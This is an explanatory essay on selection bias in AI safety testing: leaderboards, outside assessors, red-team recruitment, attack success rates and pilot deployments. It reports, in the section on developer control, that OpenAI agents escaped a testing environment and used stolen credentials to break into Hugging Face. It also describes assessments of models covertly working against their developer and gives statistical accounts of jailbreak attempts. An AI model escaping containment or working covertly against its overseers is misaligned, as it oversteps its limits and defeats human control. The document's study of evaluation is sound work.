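Sharing control with another funder may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because these were the most cited trials and researchers tend to cite successes. Trials with a publicly available protocol favoured the sponsor about as often as those without one (90% against 84%, a difference that could be due to chance). Publishing the protocol may be necessary for catching selective reporting, but doesn't seem to be enough to remove the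 sponsor's advantage.

### Private testing on a leaderboard

One well-documented case of AI developers choosing which result to publish comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. People visit the website to put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models by scores calculated from these votes. Developers have been able to test unreleased versions there under false names, see the scores privately, and then decide what to release.

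*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 private model versions on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and that Google had 10 over the first three months of 2025. It found none from university labs. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

The statistical argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A score from a limited number of votes includes some luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to have had good luck. If *N* versions are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation *s*, the highest score will exceed the true one on average by

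gain = *c* × *s*

where *c* is about 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, if the errors follow a normal distribution.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or labs scored in between. The margins of error were about 21 points, so *s* was around 11. With that much noise, publishing the better of two identical copies would raise the score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 22.

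LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is right, but ordinary noise is also why picking the highest score works. LMArena's other objections are stronger. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing, reporting roughly 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and roughly 50 for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote on the released model.

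LMArena also denied that it favoured large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Open access is fairer to developers, but it doesn't reduce the selection in the published scores.

Fresh votes remove the luck but not a real advantage that holds only for the kind of people who vote on the site. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions modelled on the site. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when such data made up 70% of the training mix, while the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and so can't establish how people would vote. That is a fair criticism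 of the number, but the pattern is still worrying because a version chosen or trained for one exposed group can improve with that group and hardly at all elsewhere.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, by April 2026 the site marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had collected enough new votes after release. Developers could still test several versions, and Arena reported the anonymous results only to them. Readers can now tell that a score is provisional, but not how many other versions the model beat.

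The same thing can happen with a safety test that no outsider sees. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions of a model, and each has a true failure rate of 5% on a category of prompts. The developer tests each version on 500 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. That version will typically show a failure rate of about 3.5%, but on new prompts the rate will go back to about 5%. The developer can easily avoid this by choosing the version with one set of prompts and reporting the result from another.

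### The case for developer control

Developers have serious reasons for keeping control of testing, but at least one, OpenAI, says that outsiders protect against "self-confirmation". The disagreement is over how much control OpenAI needs to keep.

Security is the most obvious reason. An unreleased model is worth a great deal to a thief, and a version without safeguards could help someone do harm, so OpenAI attaches strict security conditions to sensitive access. The internet incidents during outside evaluations suggest that the worry is justified. But OpenAI's own testing hasn't been secure either. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Security is a good reason to have outsiders work on the developer's premises and computers,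 but a weaker reason to let the developer choose their questions or approve their conclusions.

When outside evaluators work on the developer's computers, the developer may see their tests. It could then train its next model on them, which the Ada Lovelace Institute compares to seeing an exam paper in advance. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection, and looks at cryptography and specialised hardware as ways to provide it.

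Developers also have legal duties to their users, who tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. These duties justify withholding the text of conversations from research groups. An outside evaluator could still write the rule for drawing a sample, have the developer run it, and receive only the counts, as long as someone can check that the developer followed the rule.

Technical skill is a strong reason for developers to run some tests themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method rather than repeat the tests. It changed the procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Developers'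 skill matters much less for the problem of selection. Survey statisticians are trained to work out whether pilot users resemble the public, and AI companies have no special advantage in it.

Only the developer knows what its users ask and how often, so only the developer can weight failures by how common each situation is. This is the hardest point for critics of developer-run evaluations to answer. Outsiders can use public collections of conversations as a partial substitute, but they can't see the rest of the traffic. However, the developer's sole access also makes its results less credible, because nobody else can catch a mistake in how it weighted the failures.

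Developers have a commercial reason to find faults before their customers do, and they often fix what testers find. Ahmad and colleagues describe how red teamers found a way around DALL-E's block on sexual images, and how OpenAI strengthened the block before release. But a company can benefit from finding a fault without benefiting from publishing how common it is. Ren and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that the risk to a company's reputation gives it strong reasons not to disclose red-team results. The commercial incentive to find faults is also weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, such as the targets of harassment.

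OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on what they find. This condition rules out paying for favorable findings, but the hope of another contract could still influence an assessor.

### Outside evaluation in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that the agents' work was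 often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. With more time or more people, the investigators would presumably have relied less on the agents.

Outside testers used to see mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which testing the model does not cover. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

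OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations. The terms below come from press reports and from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, many of which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the employees they can interview |
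| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Described as "deep access". OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

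These terms are much better than three days with a finished model, but narrower than Altman promised. In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would cover less than that proposal. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

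Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, it can publicly state the conditions it worked under and the limits they placed on it, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This partly solves the problem of the missing report, because readers will at least know that a gap exists.

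The choice of subjects is a more serious limitation than the redactions for anyone who wants to know how often a model fails in general use. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. Transluce's review comes closest to covering public use, since it could find kinds of behaviour that OpenAI's tests miss. But none of the four has the stated task of checking whether OpenAI's pilot users or sampled conversations are representative of the people who use ChatGPT.

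### The October dismissals

Assessors who rely on interviews need employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property,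 which he denied. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Scripps News) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. Its October 9 statement, which Financial Express reprints in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them, and that it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the allegation was about sharing confidential information with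 an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further but did not say publicly what it was.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details of a personnel case private, but its remaining employees then have to guess what is allowed. If they think talking to an assessor could get them fired, they will say less, even if the company never intended that. An assessor would then hear about fewer faults, and would find it hard to tell whether the model had fewer or people had become more careful about what they said.

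### What laws and voluntary agreements require

Rules on outside assessment differ mainly in whether they require it or only require developers to describe it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Companies that choose to sign the accompanying Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, also commit to using qualified independent evaluators alongside their own. The code makes exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed and for cases in which the developer can't find a suitable evaluator.

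California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also centres on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

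The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls, and that the November agreements support this. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

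None of these measures appears to require developers to disclose how they chose their testers or pilot users. The state laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so they largely leave out everyday failures such as harassment or poor medical advice. An audit could also confirm that a company had fully followed its safety framework even if its pilot included almost nobody in distress, unless the framework specified who should take part.

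With little effort, a developer could disclose how many people or organisations it invited to a pilot, how it found them, how many declined, and how those who took part compare with its existing users in age, language and type of use. This would not require revealing anything about the model's design or any user's conversations. The figures would let readers make a reasonable guess at whether a biased rate was too high or too low, though they would not correct it.

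## Red-team access: what invited attackers can and cannot show

Before publishing an attack success rate, a developer has to decide who will attack the model, which version they will attack and what will count as a success. Each of these decisions can change the rate. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI makes them.

### From recruitment to a reported number

A red-teaming campaign at OpenAI starts with open questions about the model and a list of who might do harm with it and how. The company uses these to decide whom to recruit. For its o1 models, it asked scientists to assess how well the models could plan biology experiments. Recruits may be individual experts, academic groups, specialist testing firms or entrants in public contests. Ahmad and colleagues suggest varying the team by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. This variety helps testers find more kinds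 of failure, but the team represents the model's users only if someone has matched its makeup to theirs.

OpenAI then chooses what the testers will attack. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four types of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | Does its safety match the released product? |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safety measures | What the model is starting to be able to do | No |
| Before release, some safety measures | Whether the model's own refusals hold | No |
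| Before release, safeguards in the model and around it | Whether some of the surrounding safeguards hold | Perhaps not fully |
| After release | How the product holds up as users meet it | Yes, but the public already has it |

Even the version in the third row may lack the monitoring and enforcement that could close a real attacker's account after a few attempts. The match in the fourth row doesn't last, because developers keep changing a product after its release.

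The testers' instructions may describe the model, its safeguards and the risks that OpenAI most wants them to examine. Testers choose what to test in exploratory campaigns and work on assigned topics in structured ones. A tester who has read a description of the safeguards has an advantage over a member of the public.

What testers find also depends on the interface they use. Some reach the model through a programming interface, which lets them automate their attempts, and others use the ordinary product. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers to one prompt side by side. If each answer has a 5% chance of being harmful, a tester who sees four answers has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one harmful one, compared with 5% for an ordinary user who sees a single answer.

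For each finding, testers record the prompt, the answer, a category and a risk rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the answer breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave, so the company sometimes decides what counts as a failure only after seeing the attacks.

Developers may turn a red team's best prompts into an automated test. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the red team's examples. A failure rate from such a test applies to machine-written variations on attacks that a few people thought of.

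### Who the attackers are

Few red-team reports describe the attackers in any detail. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) does so for an early study at Anthropic. The 324 US crowdworkers, recruited mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, made 38,961 attacks on twelve models. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks. Among the 115 who completed a survey, 66% had a degree, compared with 32.9% of the US population. None were under 25, two were 65 or over, and one was Hispanic.

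The crowdworkers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some submitted near-identical attacks to finish faster. The researchers found no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that the crowdworkers had missed.

On average, the attackers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. That figure pools all twelve models, and one of them received 46% of the attacks because Anthropic wanted training data from it. If the researchers had assigned the same people differently, the overall rate could have been quite different. The comparisons between models are more reliable because the researchers assigned attackers to models at random, and the main results held up when they adjusted for the most prolific attackers and for differences in skill.

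Opening a red-team exercise to the public changes how attackers are selected but does not remove the selection. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise that any adult living in the United States could join. It enrolled 457 people, who presumably had more interest in breaking chatbots than most. The organisers then picked the red team for a later event from the 30 highest scorers. Picking attackers this way is good for finding faults, but success rates from the two events would differ even if the models were identical.

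*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, tested whether the identity of attackers and judges makes a difference. The project had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a model. Their instructions set a rule for the model to break and, in some cases, a demographic group to target. Members of the targeted group carried out about half of the attacks aimed at a group. They got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, and non-members did so in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

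Identity mattered more in judging the results. Annotators from the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other annotators. Those from the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. For the rule on stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing different annotators could therefore lower a developer's reported rate of hate speech by several percentage points, even if the model and the attacks stayed the same.

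In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a familiar chatbot to express that prejudice, often drawing on discrimination they had experienced or feared. They judged 52 of their 82 attacks (63%) successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Counting the ambiguous attacks as successes raises the rate to 80%.

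Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes. They may have been better at provoking biased answers or better at recognising them. The STAR results favour better recognition, though STAR involved different groups and tasks.

Kim and colleagues chose their 20 participants from 117 volunteers and excluded seven whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. The precaution was sensible, since distress rose significantly among those who took part. But it may have excluded some of the people whom a prejudiced answer from the model would hurt most.

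Red teams also talk to models about different things than ordinary users do. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from three red-team projects into 20 topics, along with real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. The shares below are calculated from their counts and cover four of the topics. The DEF CON column comes from a public contest at a hacker conference in 2023.

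| Topic | Flagged by real users | Anthropic crowdworkers | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Gender and race bias | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |

Nearly a third of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, a topic the red teams hardly touched. Flagged conversations aren't a fair sample of failures either, because users flag what they notice and dislike, and a person who believes bad advice has no reason to flag it.

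Collections of red-team prompts have similar gaps. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use such collections. They concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk tend to leave out the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends on the model, the attackers, their effort, the rules of the test and the grader.

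Attackers can succeed far more often when they make more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate policies. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Yet on a subset of the contest's data, with ten queries for each targeted behaviour, the success rate for most models was close to 100%. A reader who saw only the 3.4% figure might think the models were fairly hard to break.

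The success rate in a red-team contest depends on which attempts its rules count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models. After seeing a model's response, participants could submit the attack for judging, and they did so 67,634 times. Of those submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions. The second rate is four times as high largely because participants could discard their obvious failures before submitting.

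Rules also determine which failures count. When STAR's attackers targeted their own demographic group, the model broke the assigned rule in 26% of conversations but broke at least one rule in 41%.

Graders often disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 attacks that the crowdworkers had already rated. Agreement among the four raters was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure.

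The choice of grader affected one of the study's main findings. The attackers' own ratings showed that larger models were no easier or harder to break than smaller ones. Automated scores, however, showed that among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to break.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when two attack success rates can fairly be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks are meant to represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as what attackers know and how many attempts they get.

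Their first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A new drug isn't shown to be better if more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mistake in a published comparison of two attack methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate was counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the other had only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

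A fair comparison requires the same number of attempts on each model, but the number chosen can also determine which model looks safer. Suppose two models each receive the same 100 harmful requests. Model E always complies with 20 of them and never with the other 80. Model F has a 20% chance of complying each time it receives any of them. With one attempt per request, both have a success rate of 20%. With 50 attempts per request, E is still at 20% but F is at nearly 100%. The better number depends on whether the claim is about people who ask once or people who keep trying.

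Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times each, with no special technique. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best specialised method in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the method's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

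The second condition, measurement validity, requires each reported rate to be a good estimate of the probability it stands for. Poorly chosen prompts can undermine it. The same 160 questions were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions on political activities. A model that answers the others may be counted as unsafe when it has done nothing wrong.

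Errors by the grader can also bias the rate. If *α* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the grader catches and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected measured rate is

measured rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two models succeed half the time and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. On the first, it catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%.

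False alarms inflate the measured success rate most when successful attacks are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, a grader that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks would report a success rate of about 5.9%. Some evidence suggests that graders make more mistakes with some models than with others. One research team noticed that its graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

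Some comparisons come close to meeting both conditions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) evaluates filters of that name, which check what users send to a model and what it answers. It reports that 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the filters and 4.4% with them. Since the attacks were of the same kind in both cases, this is good evidence that the filters block most attacks of that kind. It is weaker evidence about attacks that people invent after studying the filters.

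Attack success rates from two developers' system cards are hard to compare because the developers usually use different attackers, prompts and graders, and readers often can't find out how many attempts each developer allowed.

### What one failure proves

A single genuine instance shows that a behaviour can occur, whoever finds it. OpenAI's red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered in speech, and the company built safeguards and tests for the problem.

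A single case still needs checking to confirm that the answer was harmful, that the model does it again under the same conditions, and that the version tested has the safeguards relevant to the claim. A red team that finds nothing hasn't proved that the behaviour is impossible. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines the extent to which more data can close that gap.

Even a carefully measured attack success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes a model fail half the time. If one ordinary conversation in a million contains such a prompt, it will cause one failure in two million conversations, but if one in a thousand does, it will cause one in two thousand. The red team has measured the 50%, but the developer needs data on what users type to find out how common such prompts are. Even with both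 numbers, the developer would know only how often that kind of prompt causes failures.

The US standards agency NIST has compared red teamers with people using the same applications normally. Its pilot covered a travel planner, a television guide that was supposed to avoid spoilers, and a meal planner. NIST (2025) scored each from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. These are the scores for breaking the application's rules:

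| Application | Red teamers | Ordinary-use testers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 |

Red teaming gave the higher score every time, as expected. But these are risk scores, not failure rates, and NIST warns against comparing them between applications, so they can't be used as a general rule for converting red-team results into estimates for ordinary use. The television guide, however, scored worse with ordinary-use testers (4.29) than with red teamers (3.55) on NIST's broader measure, which includes testers' own opinions.

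### Hostile users as the target population

A red team can be a better sample than a pilot deployment when the claim is about misuse. If a developer says that its model won't help people make weapons, the relevant population is people who want to make weapons, and millions of conversations about recipes would only dilute the result. But the invited attackers may still differ from hostile users in skill, time, motive and numbers.

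Invited attackers are often more skilled than the typical hostile user. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. An expert team's success rate would then overstate how often a typical hostile user succeeds. For harassment, where many unskilled people can each do some harm, crowdworkers may be the better sample. For weapons, the most capable attackers matter more, and a single expert can publish a working attack that people without the skill to devise it can use.

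Short access can bias the result in the other direction, although a criminal using the real product risks losing the account, a risk many testers don't face.

Motives affect what people try. A tester paid per conversation has a reason to work fast, and one competing for a prize has a reason to pursue whatever wins it. Someone planning a crime may need only one answer, but it has to be correct. Developers also tend, rightly, to screen out the people whose motives are closest to those of real attackers.

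The number of attackers matters most for claims that nobody will succeed. Suppose each attacker independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way through. A team of 183 then has a 17% chance of finding one, while at least one of 10,000 hostile attackers will almost certainly succeed. The team would probably find nothing even if its members matched the hostile attackers in skill, time and motive.

A developer could partly check whether its red team behaves like real attackers by comparing it with accounts closed for misuse, looking at how many attempts they made, how long they persisted and what they asked for. The comparison would miss hostile users the developer never caught, who may well be the most skilled, but it would be better than assuming that the two groups behave alike.

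### An invited test and a public one

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers with invited attackers and then with the public. The full research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that Anthropic received 800 applications for the invited test and chose 405 people for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. About 183 of them took part actively. The public demonstration followed in February 2025. In both tests, Anthropic looked for a universal success, meaning one approach that got detailed answers to every question on a list of dangerous topics.

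| | Invited test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 |
| People who got answers to every question | not reported | 4 |
| Universal successes | 0 | 1 |

The public may have found what the invited experts missed partly because it was a larger and more varied group, but the tests also differed in other ways. The invited attackers faced a prototype that refused too many harmless requests, which Anthropic improved before the public demonstration. They had ten questions, and the public had eight on a narrower subject. In the demonstration, an automated grader also told people whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic acknowledges that this made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to try out the instructions to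 learn whether they worked.

Chance could also account for the difference. If universal successes turned up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, the invited attackers would have found about 1.3 on average, with a 28% chance of finding none. Because the invited attackers' hours are uncertain, that chance could be anywhere from about 13% to 42%.

The timing of the successes is more informative. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. If Anthropic had run the same demonstration for only five days, it would have reported no successes of either kind.

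Anthropic has since tested a successor to these filters. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability and no attack that worked universally. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. That rate would have halved if the attackers had made another 198,000 attempts without finding a second vulnerability, and it doesn't measure how often someone who already knew about the first could exploit it.

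## Pilot deployments and staged releases: how early users differ from later ones

Most people in a pilot want the model to work, so a pilot tends to make failures look rarer than they will be after release. A staged release is a series of pilots, each open to more people than the last. Later users often differ from early ones, and they often use the product under looser conditions.

### Filters between a pilot and general release

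The developer chooses the pilot sites and has good reason to start where the product is likely to work, which lowers the measured failure rate. Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) gives an example from medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on a hardened artery in the neck, using only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The operation did fairly well and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. A developer that pilots a legal assistant at firms where a lawyer checks every citation could similarly underestimate failures at firms without that check.

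People then decide whether to join. Volunteers tend to know the product and phrase their requests clearly, which also lowers the rate. But they may use the product far more than other people. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). If a harm grows with use, a pilot full of enthusiasts could overstate how many users the harm affects.

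Developers often block the riskiest uses during a pilot, which lowers the rate again. If the block stays in place after release, it is part of the product and causes no bias. The pilot becomes misleading when the developer lifts the block and people start doing things that nobody in the pilot could.

Closer supervision can raise or lower the rate. A doctor who reviews every prescription will stop some bad ones, so fewer patients come to harm, but will also notice mistakes that nobody would otherwise have recorded. A supervised pilot therefore tends to understate harm to users while giving a fuller count of the model's errors.

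A short trial misses problems that take months to develop, such as users coming to trust the model and no longer checking its work. It can also overstate mistakes that beginners make and soon learn to avoid. The problems it misses probably matter more for safety.

Attackers have little reason to target a product with few users, so a pilot will usually show fewer real attacks than the product will face later.

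The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose a person in distress is half as likely as an ordinary user to be at a chosen site, half as likely to volunteer, and half as likely to stay once the developer blocks conversations about health. That person is one-eighth as likely as an ordinary user to take part in the pilot. If the public has 8 distressed people for every 90 ordinary users, the pilot will have about 1 for every 90. Filters that each seem mild can together remove most of the people with whom the model fails most often.

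### Opower's energy reports

The best measurement of pilot selection comes from trials in household electricity. Opower, an American company, worked with electric utilities to send households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. At nearly every utility, the households that received letters were chosen at random, so each site produced a sound estimate of how much electricity the letters saved there. Allcott had the results of 111 such trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

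He used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. The letters cut electricity use at those later sites by 1.26% in the first year. One of his two methods gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high, which overstated the saving by about a third. The other was 0.66 points too high, which overstated it by about half. In a nationwide programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

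Both methods already adjusted for differences between the early and late households, but in one of them the adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the first ten sites, and the later sites had more of these homes, so the adjustment raised the prediction, although the true figure was lower. When Allcott predicted each later site separately, his predictions did not correlate with the actual savings.

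He found several reasons why the early sites did better. Utilities often started with the households that used the most electricity and so had the most to save, then expanded to others. On average, each new site at a utility saved 0.09 points less than the one before it. Richer and more environmentally minded areas also tended to join earlier, and their residents responded more to the letters. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they gave less attention to what the utility sent them.

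Only the choice of heavy users seems to have been a deliberate attempt to start where the letters would work best. Opower's founders began with people they knew, called other utilities that might be interested, and went ahead with any that agreed. They talked to 50 to 100 utilities to get the first ten, and had little idea how the results would vary. An AI developer could recruit pilot sites the same way and unintentionally get results that make its model look better than it is.

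Spreading ten trials around the country averages out the peculiarities of each site, but it removes this bias only if early sites are no different on average from later ones. If the first ten sites all joined because they were keen, their average is a good estimate for keen sites. Savings varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically have been off by about 0.14 points, much less than the error in Allcott's predictions.

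Adding more sites reduced the error slowly. When Allcott averaged the results in the order in which the sites had started, the error did not approach that of random selection until only the last 10 to 30 of the 111 sites remained. Accounting for the utility traits he could measure didn't solve the problem either, because they explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

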